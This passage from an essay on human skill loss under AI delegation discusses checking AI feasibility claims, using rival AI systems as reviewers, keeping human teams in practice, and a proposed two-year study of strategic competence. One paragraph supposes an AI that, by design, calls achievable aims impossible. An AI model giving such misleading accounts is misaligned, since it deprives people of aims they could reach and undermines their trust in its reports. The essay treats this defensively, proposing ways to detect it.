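AI systems might keep the knowledge that people lose. A system that did the work could record every attempt, including the failures that people seldom write down, and it would not retire. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human expertise takes years to develop and can't be copied directly, while AI systems can be copied. AI could also speed up reinvention by comparing many possible causes of a failure, such as the one that delayed Fogbank for months. An organization that relied on AI might be less likely than any earlier organization to forget how to make things.

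This is a good answer to the fear of losing production knowledge, as long as the organization keeps access to the system. When HaraldvonBlauzahn posted the April essay on another programmers' forum, one commenter asked what would happen if the few companies that own the best AI cut off their users, and another replied that people can run open models themselves. But even with guaranteed access, people would rely on the AI's account of what is possible, and somebody would have to check it.

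Claims that something is possible are fairly easy to check. If an AI system says it can finish a project in a year, its users will know by the end of that year whether it was right, provided they can tell a finished project from one that only looks finished. Claims that something is impossible are much harder to check, because people usually respond by not trying. An AI system that was too pessimistic about certain aims, by mistake or by design, could keep people from pursuing them for decades without causing a visible failure.

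People could check for this by paying for some attempts at aims the AI had advised against. Suppose that one in ten of the aims it calls impossible is in fact achievable, and that a serious attempt at an achievable aim always succeeds. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is then

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The test would be cheap for small software projects but extremely expensive for reactors. Someone other than the original AI would also have to make the attempts, because whatever led that AI to wrongly judge an aim impossible might also cause it to fail when it tried.

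A second AI system could help people check the first one's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people review AI decisions at all, they may need more AI to do it. That is a serious problem only if the systems tend to make the same mistakes. At Minot, four checks failed together because everyone shared the same false belief, and AI systems trained on similar material could share one too. But when two systems built by different companies disagree, people at least know which decisions to examine.

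The other safeguard is to keep some people in practice. Vallor suggests automating only where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, so that soldiers still make real decisions elsewhere. A company could similarly have a small team carry out part of its work without AI. Competition would discourage this, because the team would be slow and expensive, so a government or professional body might have to require it of everyone.

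The hardest objection to answer is that people may no longer need the old skill. Nelson's experience of sailing ships would have been little use to Jellicoe. A manager who still relied on what she learned in 2020 about how long programs take to write would reject many projects that AI could now finish in a day. She needs to know what AI can do, and she can learn that by directing it, much as weapons scientists developed new skills by studying ageing warheads. If AI systems become better than people at judging how to achieve an aim, she could compare their forecasts and choose the aim she values most, as a patient does with a good doctor.

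Nothing in the record rules this out, but she would need good reason to trust the forecasts. The best reason is a record of earlier forecasts that came true, and keeping one requires patience and honesty but little skill at execution. This would work well for frequent decisions whose results soon become clear. Rare decisions with slow or disputed results would leave no such record, and the argument that people would set worse goals without noticing is strongest for these decisions. But human judgment has seldom been properly tested in those cases either, so people might be losing less than they think.

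### A study that would measure strategic competence

None of the present evidence measures strategic competence. Anthropic's figures count code and tasks, and J.D. Power's survey covers new-car quality. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and found both hope and concern, but people's opinions of their own work are a poor guide to how well they choose aims. Trials of individual skill come closer to measuring strategic competence, but they still test something narrower, such as how well programmers understood a new tool after learning it with AI help (Shen and Tamkin, 2026).

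A better study would use a field with short projects and clear results, such as small software products. Researchers could recruit about 240 people at the start of their careers and assign them at random to one of four ways of working for two years:

- doing most of the execution themselves
- setting goals for AI agents and seeing only the results
- delegating to AI agents, but carrying out one project in five by hand
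- delegating everything, and practising on simulated projects with feedback.

Every six months, participants would receive the same budget and the same 20 proposals. They would choose which to fund and estimate the probability that a team could finish each one within its budget. Independent teams using the best AI then available would attempt all 20, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a rejected project would have been a better choice. Few researchers could have afforded this when people wrote all software by hand.

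The researchers would score the two halves of strategic competence separately. They could measure how well participants judged means with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a project an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. To measure how well participants chose aims, the researchers would ask the intended users to rate the finished products without telling them who had funded each one.

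Participants would make half of their forecasts alone and half with an AI's advice. The researchers would make some of the advice wrong on purpose, to see whether people who had done the work were better at spotting bad advice. Participants would also estimate their own scores, so the researchers could see whether those who judged badly knew it.

The study would not need to be enormous. Suppose that people who do the work correctly judge whether a project is feasible 70% of the time, and people who only delegate do so 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group must supply about

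(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 353

independent judgments. One person's judgments tend to resemble each other, however. If the correlation between them is 0.1 and each person makes 20, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to a little over 1,000. That is just over 50 people in each group, so 60 would leave room for some to drop out.

Two years is too short to show what happens after the last experienced colleagues retire, and the participants would have to avoid learning from the other groups. Software also gives quick feedback, so we could infer little about wars or reactors from finding no loss of skill there. Finding a loss would be more worrying, because judgment should be easier to keep in a field where people soon learn whether they were right.

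Organizations could start a simpler version now by asking veterans and newcomers to forecast the results of the same projects before work begins, then checking both sets against what happens. Without random assignment, they could not be sure that experience carrying out decisions explained any difference. But they would have a baseline, which they can collect only while the veterans are still at work.
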